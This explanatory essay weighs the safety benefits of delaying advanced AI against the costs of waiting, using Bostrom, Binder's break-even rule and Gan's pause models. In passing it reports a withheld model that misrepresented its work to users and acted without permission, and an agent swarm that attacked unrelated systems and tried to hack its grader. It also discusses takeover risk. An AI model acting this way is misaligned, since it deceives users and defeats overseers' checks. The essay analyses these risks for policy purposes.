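# Weighing the safety gained from a year's delay of advanced AI against the costs of waiting

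## What a year's delay gains and what it costs

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Authors who write about its timing also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or superintelligence, and their arguments are mostly the same whichever term they use. A year's delay means that developers deploy it at scale twelve months later than they otherwise would have. Most models represent that deployment as a single launch date.

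The case for delay is that launching advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Launch risk, which many people call p(doom), is the probability that a launch at a given date causes such a catastrophe. Another year is valuable if safety researchers can use it to lower that probability. But people will die during that year whom advanced AI might have saved, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could break out. Whether to wait depends on how large these gains and losses are.

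### What the extra year contains

The value of a year's delay depends largely on what slows down and what continues. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a device that accelerates everything, and pointed out that it would merely rescale time. A device that slowed everything would also make no difference, because the launch would come later by the calendar but safety researchers would have got exactly as far as they would have without it. So the delay people argue about has to be one in which developers hold back the launch, or the capabilities that lead up to it, while safety research continues at close to its previous speed.

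Bostrom gave two reasons to expect launch risk to fall during such a wait. First, researchers would make progress on the control problem, which is how to get a superintelligence to do what its makers want. When he wrote, most of the best ideas about it were no more than a decade or so old, and he thought progress might continue for a century or more if the problem proved very hard. Second, wider trends such as better coordination between countries might help, though he said the strength of this reason depends on how optimistic one is about those trends. He was describing a decline over several decades, which is a reason to prefer later dates to very early ones. But this doesn't show how much a single year would reduce the risk, and the decline need not be even.

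Delay would also give people more time to live before a possible catastrophe. Bostrom argued that if some future step were certain to destroy humanity, people ought to slow down so that more generations could live first. He thought such certainty overly pessimistic, but delay still has a smaller benefit when the probability is lower. At a launch risk of 20 percent, a year's delay has a one-in-five chance of giving everyone a year of life they would otherwise have lost.

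The drawback of waiting is that people will keep dying of cancer, heart disease, infections and old age during the delay. How many of them an earlier launch would save is much less certain, because the launch would have to go well, and people would then have to turn the AI's capabilities into treatments and get those to patients.

Other benefits are delayed but not lost. A country that becomes rich in 2041 instead of 2040 loses a year of higher income, whereas a patient who dies in 2040 never receives a treatment that arrives in 2041. Delay also slightly reduces even the most distant benefits. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) considers the galaxies that recede beyond humanity's reach each year, which amount to about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. If the value of the future is proportional to that reach, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth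 about five thousand times as much as the galaxies lost in a year.

The political setting will also have changed by a later launch, for better or worse. Bostrom stressed that who develops a technology, and in what context, matters as well as when. A year might let governments agree on rules or let a less careful developer catch up. Political tension also adds to other dangers. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk.

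### State risk and transition risk

Some dangers grow with the time one spends exposed to them and others don't. In the standard terms, which come from Bostrom's book, a state risk comes with being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as one stays there. A step risk comes with moving from one condition to another and ends once the move is complete. Ord discusses the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* but uses "transition risk" instead of "step risk".

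An asteroid impact is the plainest state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example in its simplest form: as long as nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is likelier to have struck us by 2030 than by 2029, simply because there has been another year for it to arrive. The measure for this kind of danger is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Economists use it too; Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, define it for their purpose as the risk of existential catastrophe per period. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the chance of a catastrophe at some point in *T* years is

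1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

If *h* is 0.1 percent a year, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, the risk is about 2 percent over twenty years and about 1 percent over ten. Halving the time spent in the exposed condition therefore roughly halves the risk. Bostrom compares this to the situation of a soldier who has poked his head above the parapet within range of a sniper and should get it down fast.

Crossing a minefield is different because, as Bostrom remarks, running twice as fast does not halve the risk. A traveller who must cross would do better to spend today searching with a metal detector and set off tomorrow. If crossing today carries a 10 percent chance of death, a day's work with the detector might lower it to 9 percent. Waiting adds no risk from the mines, because they only endanger people who are walking on them. Without the detector, the risk tomorrow would still be 10 percent.

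Bostrom suggested that creating superintelligence might be a risk of this sort if the takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is fast. The danger would then depend on how people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the climb took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

Human-made dangers can be state risks as well as transition risks. Bostrom counted nuclear war as a state risk because its cumulative chance grows for as long as countries live without a common authority over them. AI poses both kinds of risk, since people can misuse existing models month after month, whether or not a more advanced system is ever launched. The EA Forum entry is therefore a little hasty when it infers, from the much greater share of risk that is human-made, that most existential risk comes from transitions.

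Humanity's position combines the two examples. It resembles that of the soldier if he were under sniper fire at the edge of the minefield, with safety on the far side. Each hour he spends with the detector makes the crossing less dangerous but gives the sniper more shots. If he crosses at once, his risk of dying is 10 percent. If he waits, the crossing risk drops to 9 percent, but he must first survive the sniper. If the sniper hazard over that period is 0.1 percent, his total risk is 1 − 0.999 × 0.91, or about 9.1 percent, and he should wait. If the hazard is 2 percent, the total is about 10.8 percent, and he should go. The two choices are equally risky at some hazard between these. One can also fix the hazard and solve for the break-even launch risk.

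The calculation assumes that the sniper cannot hit anyone on the far side. If he can, he will shoot at the soldier whether or not the soldier waits, so waiting adds no extra risk from the sniper. Bostrom attached the same condition to his case for haste. He wrote that state risks favour acceleration if there is a realistic prospect of reaching a later era in which the remaining existential risks are much lower. He thought a superintelligence could bring that era about by countering asteroids and natural pandemics, making fewer mistakes than people do and, if it had no rivals, ending wars and technology races. The background hazard, which is the yearly hazard from everything except the launch, therefore counts against delay only to the extent that a successful launch would have reduced it.

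Bostrom also saw an argument for haste in the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence would reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so if nanotechnology came first, humanity would face the risks of both rather than those of superintelligence alone. This could favour speed even if superintelligence were the riskiest technology. But he noted that the argument assumes the launch of superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. If preparation lowers that risk, waiting can be safer. He thought the balance favoured waiting, because he judged the state risk of his day to be low enough that an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely, while ten more years of preparation might well make later steps significantly safer.

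He limited this to delays at times when state risk is low, which matters to anyone applying his conclusion more than a decade later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to the date of AI's arrival and adds that a longer wait exposes humanity to transition risks from other new technologies. A delay that spans the arrival of some dangerous new biotechnology could be much riskier than an average year's hazard would suggest.

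Bostrom's estimate may also have been too low from the start. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, summarises an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen any trace of an alien civilisation. At least one step between a bare star and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extraordinarily hard. This step is called the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of humanity, something tends to stop civilisations at about the present stage. A rogue AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would presumably spread through space too and be just as visible. That leaves dangers that come before AI, including ones nobody has thought of, which makes waiting look worse.

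But the argument is fragile. The hard step may be behind us, for instance at the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible alien civilisations is no cause for alarm. A participant in the same discussion also replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising anything.

### Whose losses count

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about delay, because they may be counting effects on different people. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction is terrible on this view because of what it does to those people, and the absence of the generations who might have followed doesn't make it worse.

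On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too. Extinction therefore also prevents every good life that would have come later, and that loss could be many times greater than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Even a small cut in extinction risk can outweigh a year of ordinary deaths on the impersonal view. Those deaths weigh far more on the person-affecting view, because someone who dies during the wait loses everything the launch could have given her. *Superintelligence* therefore treats the person-affecting view as a reason for speed, and in 2026 Bostrom modeled the best launch date for people alive today. But the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 27* point out that existing people have much more to lose in a catastrophe once they have a reasonable chance of very long lives, so even someone who cares only about existing people should be careful about accepting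 more risk for the sake of speed.

### Two decisions about delay in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that Astra was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but did poorly on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI shifted its attention to improving the safety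 of later models, which it expected to be more capable still.

OpenAI held back only one product, and much less than human extinction was at stake, but the trade-off was of the same kind. Customers went without a more capable model, and OpenAI avoided releasing a model it considered unreliable. The episode also bears on Bostrom's 2014 assumption that trial and error would play only a limited part in solving the control problem, because OpenAI's researchers found these faults by testing a working model. Testing might not reveal a superintelligence's faults as easily.

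Two weeks earlier, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in the development of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", according to Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Amodei asked for the lopsided kind of delay, in which capabilities slow down and safety work does not. Four days after the essay appeared, the technology industry was openly split over the idea, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed a far longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

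Even a wait until 2040 can be judged one year at a time, by asking whether each extra year would reduce launch risk enough to outweigh the losses from waiting that year.

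## The break-even rule for waiting one more year

In 2021 Damon Binder worked out how risky a launch has to be for another year's wait to be worthwhile. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls the result "a minimalist timing model". Its only inputs are the launch risk, the background hazard and the rate of safety progress.

In the model, humanity can launch advanced AI whenever it likes. Until it does, it faces a background hazard of *d* a year. A launch succeeds with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the launch risk at that moment. A failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one makes humanity safe for good. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until the launch and the launch succeeds. All successes count as equally good, and what people enjoy or suffer before the launch makes no difference.

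### Deriving the rule

Let *A*(*t*) be the probability that humanity is still alive after *t* years without a launch. It shrinks at the rate *d*:

*A*′ = −*d* × *A*.

The overall chance of success from launching at time *t* is *W* = *A* × *q*. Differentiating this and dividing by *W* gives

*W*′ / *W* = *q*′ / *q* − *d*.

The first term on the right is the proportional rate at which waiting raises a launch's chance of success. The second is the rate at which waiting lowers humanity's chance of surviving until launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *q*′ / *q* is greater than *d*.

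To get a break-even risk from this, one has to assume something about safety progress. Suppose launch risk falls exponentially at a rate *r*, so that each year of work removes the same proportion of whatever risk is left. Then *q* rises by *r* × *p* a year, and waiting pays while

*r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) > *d*.

Solving for *p* gives the break-even launch risk:

*p*\* = *d* / (*d* + *r*).

Waiting is better above *p*\*, and launching is better below it. If *r* is 10 percent a year and *d* is 0.1 percent, *p*\* is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1 percent. If *d* is 1 percent, *p*\* is about 9 percent. Both inputs are very uncertain, and these values are only for illustration.

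The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of *r* to *d*. It is also 9 percent if *d* stays at 0.1 percent and *r* drops to 1 percent. So slow safety progress is a reason to accept a riskier launch, because waiting achieves less.

The table shows what a single year does when *d* is 0.1 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Launch risk now | Chance of success if launched now | Chance of success if launched in a year |
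| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80.00% | 81.92% |
| 5% | 95.00% | 95.40% |
| 1% | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| 0.5% | 99.50% | 99.45% |

If launch risk is 5 percent, a year's work lowers it to 4.5 percent. Humanity has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving the year, so its overall chance of success rises from 95.0 to about 95.4 percent. If launch risk is 1 percent, the work lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, which is offset by the background hazard during that year.

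Someone who starts with a launch risk of 5 percent should wait about fifteen years, until that risk falls to 1 percent. Seen from the start, this plan has about a 97.5 percent chance of success. Most of the remaining 2.5 points is the risk of extinction during the wait.

### Why some launch eventually beats none

If the background hazard never goes away, humanity cannot survive indefinitely without a launch. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Even a very dangerous launch is then better than never launching, though it may still be worth waiting a long time first.

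This conclusion depends on the hazard lasting. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that a richer society will sacrifice more for safety, so the hazard may eventually fall. If it started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every fifty years, humanity would have about a 93 percent chance of surviving forever without advanced AI. Launching advanced AI with a lower chance of success would make survival less likely. But a society that stopped developing technology might never reduce the hazard. In the 2025 version of their paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero once any risky technology exists.

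### Actors with more to fear than humanity has

A government can fall in a war that humanity survives, so a government that cares mainly about its own survival will use a higher background hazard in the formula than humanity's. Suppose it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, while the hazard to humanity is 0.1 percent. With *r* at 10 percent, the government will launch once the risk falls to 9 percent, whereas humanity would do best to wait until it falls to 1 percent.

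At a launch risk of 9 percent, another year would raise humanity's chance of success from 91.0 to about 91.8 percent. The government's own chance of surviving and succeeding would stay at about 91.0 percent, so it gains nothing by waiting. Even a government that is careful and right about the danger could therefore launch too early for everyone else.

Binder saw that this could make publishing safety research lead to an earlier and riskier launch than keeping it private. Suppose that launch risk is 12 percent, so the government is still waiting, and a more careful developer discovers a technique that cuts the risk to 8 percent. If the developer publishes it, the government launches at once and humanity's chance of success is 92 percent. If the developer keeps it private and works for two more years, its own launch risk falls to about 6.5 percent. The government's risk falls only to 9.7 percent,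 so it still hasn't launched. The developer can then launch with an overall chance of success of about 93.3 percent, counting the background hazard of those two years.

But publishing is harmful here only because the careful developer would otherwise have launched first. Without that developer, the government would have waited until its risk reached 9 percent and then launched. Publication would have led it to launch sooner and at 8 percent risk, and both changes are better for humanity. Safety work can backfire only if something other than the danger itself, such as a more careful rival or a treaty, was about to prevent the bad launch.

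### Risk compensation

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, meaning that people use a safer system more dangerously. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe the same problem as a "dangerous valley", in which an AI system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. They suggest licensing, so regulators can block deployments riskier than society will accept, and strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so reckless actors cannot steal them. They expect such measures to keep alignment work very beneficial overall.

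The effect can arise without any rival, as Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows with a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let *c* be the system's capability, measured by its benefit to the lab, and *s* the amount of safety work that others have done. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*c*/*s*). If *k* is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe, it will maximise

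(*c* + *k*) × *e*^(−*c*/*s*).

The lab's best choice is *c* = *s* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *s* is below *k*. If *k* = 1, a lab with one unit of safety work deploys nothing, so there is no risk. With two units it deploys a system of capability 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 61 percent. With four units it chooses capability 3, and that chance falls to about 47 percent. Doubling the safety work from two units to four makes catastrophe more likely because the lab responds by tripling capability.

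The result holds only if the lab can always gain a lot from more capability. Trammell uses aircraft as a comparison. If planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which competition between companies can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and the group thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Safety work helps most reliably when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they can't respond to it by pushing further.

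The amount of restraint therefore matters a great deal. One reader of Trammell's notes doubted that AI companies were holding back much for safety, and Trammell agreed, though he thought this might well change. OpenAI's decision in 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it is changing. When a company is holding back a model, a technique that fixes only some of the model's faults might be enough for the company to release it.

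### Where the simple model can go wrong

Binder assumes that a successful launch removes the whole background hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same assumption. When a reviewer questioned it, the author replied that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, be powerful enough to greatly reduce all existential risks. That is fair as a definition, but a real launch could go well and still produce a less powerful system.

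Advanced AI may also arrive through many small advances and deployments, with no single launch date. Bostrom accepts this possibility but expects the main considerations to still apply. Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a way to check that expectation. It spreads the danger over a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Some of the hazard is a state risk from having powerful systems in use, and the rest is a transition risk from training stronger ones.

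Slowing down lets researchers learn more before each advance, but it also means more months spent with systems that are already dangerous. If all the hazard came from systems in use, at a rate that only safety research could lower, slower development would increase the total risk. In Gan's baseline, new advances and systems in use contribute equally to the hazard, and delay lowers the total risk. Starting from full speed, one more month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, out of a total of 1.39. The gain is this large partly because he starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The comparison between safety gained and exposure added therefore still applies when there is no single launch date, but some of the exposure now comes from AI itself.

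The assumption of a single decision-maker is harder to defend because, as Bostrom says, nobody has full control over when advanced AI arrives. In Gan's model, three competing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months. Each lab wants to arrive first and counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds, so all three could know the break-even risk exactly and still go too fast.

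But competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival did not. An arrangement in which the leader pauses can then hold. At intermediate hazards, either pattern can hold. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, just as it strengthens the case for waiting in Binder's model.

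People may also copy a rival's risk-taking even if they don't like taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants became more likely to choose unsafe development once a competitor had done so, because staying safe meant falling behind. They were playing an idealised game that could not cause a real catastrophe, so the result is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how strong it would be on a company or a government.

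Safety progress need not be steady, either. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that launch risk falls in a straight line from 50 percent, by about one percentage point a year. Because each year's gain is the same, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches zero, provided the background hazard is well below 1 percent a year. If each year instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year's gain would be the same, but with a background hazard *d* of 0.1 percent a year, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to just under 5 percent. A reader found it hard to believe that going from 50 to 49 percent would take as long as going from 2 to 1. The essay's author replied that more researchers and more relevant research might cancel out diminishing returns, and later added an exponential curve to his graph.

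Bostrom expects progress to be moderate until AGI exists, then very rapid for some weeks or months while researchers study the real system, still fast for perhaps another year, and slower after that. The break-even risk would rise as progress slowed. With *d* at 0.1 percent, it is about 0.2 percent when *r* is 50 percent a year and about 9 percent when *r* is 1 percent. One would therefore usually wait through the rapid progress and launch some time after it slows.

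The rule can mislead when such a burst still lies ahead, because it only compares launching now with launching slightly later. Suppose launch risk is 5 percent and safety work will remove a hundredth of it this year but half of what remains next year. Waiting one year lowers the chance of success from 95.00 to 94.95 percent, so the rule favours an immediate launch. Waiting two years raises it to 97.3 percent. Finding the best date means comparing all the possible dates, which requires a forecast of safety progress over the whole period.

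Test results can change that forecast along the way. When Bostrom adds tests to his model, the decision-maker plans to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. The tests he imagines are good at identifying terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, so they would be little help in deciding whether launch risk had fallen to 1 percent.

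## How much risk a year of safety work removes

The break-even rule requires a rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Researchers can measure how often a model lies or breaks rules in tests, and whether a new technique makes it do so less often. But they don't know how to estimate from these results how much the technique lowers the probability of existential catastrophe.

People who argue for delay have therefore had to guess. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published unusually specific guesses, and Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out what they imply about the value of each month.

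### What developers would do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that extra time is worth much more now than when people first called for a pause. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive in sophisticated ways, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment.

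Amodei changed his mind about the urgency partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also swayed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. He worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei doesn't say how far the risk would fall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says the right choices can make the risks "very small".

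The AI Futures Project has been more willing to give numbers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

- The government could order a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers.
- It could set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off capability research as safety work.
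- It could forbid companies to use their newest models for AI research, allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's operations were, and no company could incur more than, say, a 1 percent existential risk per month.

The group admits that this last threshold is "enormously high". American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

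It also gave an example of what such a cap might achieve. Suppose that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the risk might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave these figures only "for the sake of example".

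Getting a full year of delay takes a surprisingly strong intervention. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports projections that this would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that goes into capabilities at 15 percent to gain roughly a year. The company in its example starts by using 64 percent of its compute for capability research.

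### What a month's pause is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what happens if a lab stops partway through the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff. The catastrophe at issue is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The lab in this scenario divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research.

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later hazard in the same proportion. In his scenario a month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of the hazard still to come, including the hazard from models that nobody has built yet. A pause is therefore most valuable when most of the danger lies ahead. Its cost is that people spend longer with the current model, which may already be dangerous. The net value of a month is

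*v* = *m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the knowledge gained per month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. Training stronger models is a transition risk, which stops during the pause and so contributes only to *A*.

To put numbers in this formula, one adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to *H* = 1.386. At the start of the takeoff all of that lies ahead, and the current model adds only 0.00235 a month. With *m* at 0.0861,

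*v* = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

Pausing for that one month lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

Gan makes the same comparison as Binder's rule, except that he weighs safety progress against the hazard from AI that is already running instead of the background hazard. He leaves out nuclear wars, pandemics and the patients who die during the pause, so *v* measures only how much safer AI becomes.

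A twelve-month pause multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The wait itself adds only about 0.018, because the lab's model is not yet very dangerous. The total hazard is 0.511, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The lab can reduce the risk further by moving its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, which raises safety research's share of all compute from 5 percent to 55 percent. Gan assumes that extra compute has diminishing returns and that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can study models it has already deployed. Eleven times the compute therefore makes learning only 2.16 times as fast, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 15 percent.

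### How much of this is assumed

The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to Gan's model, because he set safety progress at 8.3 percent a month so that a 12-month pause would reproduce the AI Futures Project's example. The model's estimate of a 15 percent chance of catastrophe after the more intensive pause depends on that choice. If the group had written 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give safety progress of about 3.6 percent a month and a 43 percent chance of catastrophe after the more intensive pause.

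Moreover, the group's 40 percent figure described a regime in which assessors judge each company's risk and the government enforces a limit. Gan says that treating this as a 12-month pause is a modelling assumption. Westover (2026) has since criticised the regime on the group's own blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects companies to continue dangerously with official approval. If he is right, the regime might achieve much less than the 40 percent figure implies.

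The gain also depends on the starting risk. Gan points out that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, a 12-month pause would lower it to about 4 percent, a gain of six percentage points instead of 35. IFP, a Washington think tank that examined the case for pacing, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but considered the risks this might pose "less understood".

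The monthly figure also becomes less reliable over longer pauses. At a steady 8.3 percent a month, a five-year pause would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 3 percent. But the easiest discoveries would very likely come first, in which case the fifth year would remove less risk than Gan's constant rate implies.

### Pausing early or late

In Gan's scenario, the first month is the best time to pause. Capability rises slowly for about a year, then accelerates so sharply that the lab gets through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Those three months account for three quarters of the total hazard. By the end, the hazard from just running the current model is about 0.6 a month, about 250 times what it was at the start.

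With the usual share of safety research, pausing for a month stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 of the 18. A lab that pauses after that keeps a dangerous model running while it learns how to make the short remaining period safer. The cutoff moves to month 16.7 if the lab shifts its research compute to safety, and to month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

This turning point depends on the lab keeping its model in use. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company that catches its model doing something obviously misaligned should withdraw it until good mitigations are available. Doing so would reduce *w*, so a late pause could still be worthwhile. Gan also stops counting danger once the takeoff is over. If AI remained dangerous afterwards, there would be much more danger left for knowledge gained in the last weeks to reduce.

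The AI Futures Project thinks it matters most to slow down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. Gan tests this by assuming safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. He also considers the case where half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause with research compute moved to safety.

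| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Higher productivity alone does not justify delaying the pause, because much of the increase comes in the last three months, when holding AI at its current level is already dangerous, and because knowledge gained at the start protects people throughout the takeoff. Fading knowledge alone moves the best date for the pause by only two months, with almost no benefit. A much later pause is better only when both changes occur together, and it then leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30 percent.

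Choosing the best date to begin the pause gains three percentage points in the most favourable case, whereas losing half the early knowledge takes away about fifteen. Whether lessons from today's models will apply to later ones therefore matters far more than exactly when the pause begins.

### Planning without knowing the rate

A government would have to choose its rules before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan imagines a government that promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 4.9 percent a month, and that no stage of development will come more than a year late. The one-year limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up.

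Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times this ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. If all compute goes to safety work and research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The 18-month takeoff plus a year's delay allows 30 months. But if research is only half as productive, the task takes more than 34 months, and the government cannot keep both promises under any rules.

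Gan examines a policy in which the lab spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can keep up the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it spends the rest on safety. Gan finds that this policy works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

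Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the lab could keep both promises with seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent. A government that knows less about safety research must therefore impose a delay that causes customers to lose more value to make the same promises.

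### Whether delay reduces the risk at all

Some advocates of delay think a well-timed slowdown of about five years could at least halve existential risk, because it would massively increase how much safety work gets done. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, doubts that even a long and well-timed delay would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount. He acknowledged at the time that he had done little to justify this view, so it is hard to tell which part of the case for delay he rejects.

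This disagreement can decide whether waiting is worthwhile. To halve the risk in five years, safety work must remove about 13 percent of the remaining risk each year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the break-even launch risk is then about 0.7 percent. If five years of work removed only 1 percent of the risk, the break-even launch risk would be about 33 percent. Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and thinks a launch today has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, should therefore wait if safety work can halve the risk in five years, but launch now if it is as unproductive as Barnett suspects.

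Estimates of AI risk under different policies don't settle how much risk a year of safety work removes. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the most ambitious of his plans and 75 percent where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. But the plans differ in how much institutions support safety as well as in how much time they allow, so a sceptic could accept both figures and credit the lower risk to better institutions.

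Amodei's own argument can be used to support Barnett's doubt. If research on the models of 2023 would have taught people little about those of 2026, research on the models of 2026 may teach them little about superintelligence. Amodei would presumably answer that models can now deceive and act as agents, so researchers can observe the kinds of behaviour they fear. That makes it more plausible that lessons carry over, but a superintelligence might still fail in ways that no weaker model does.

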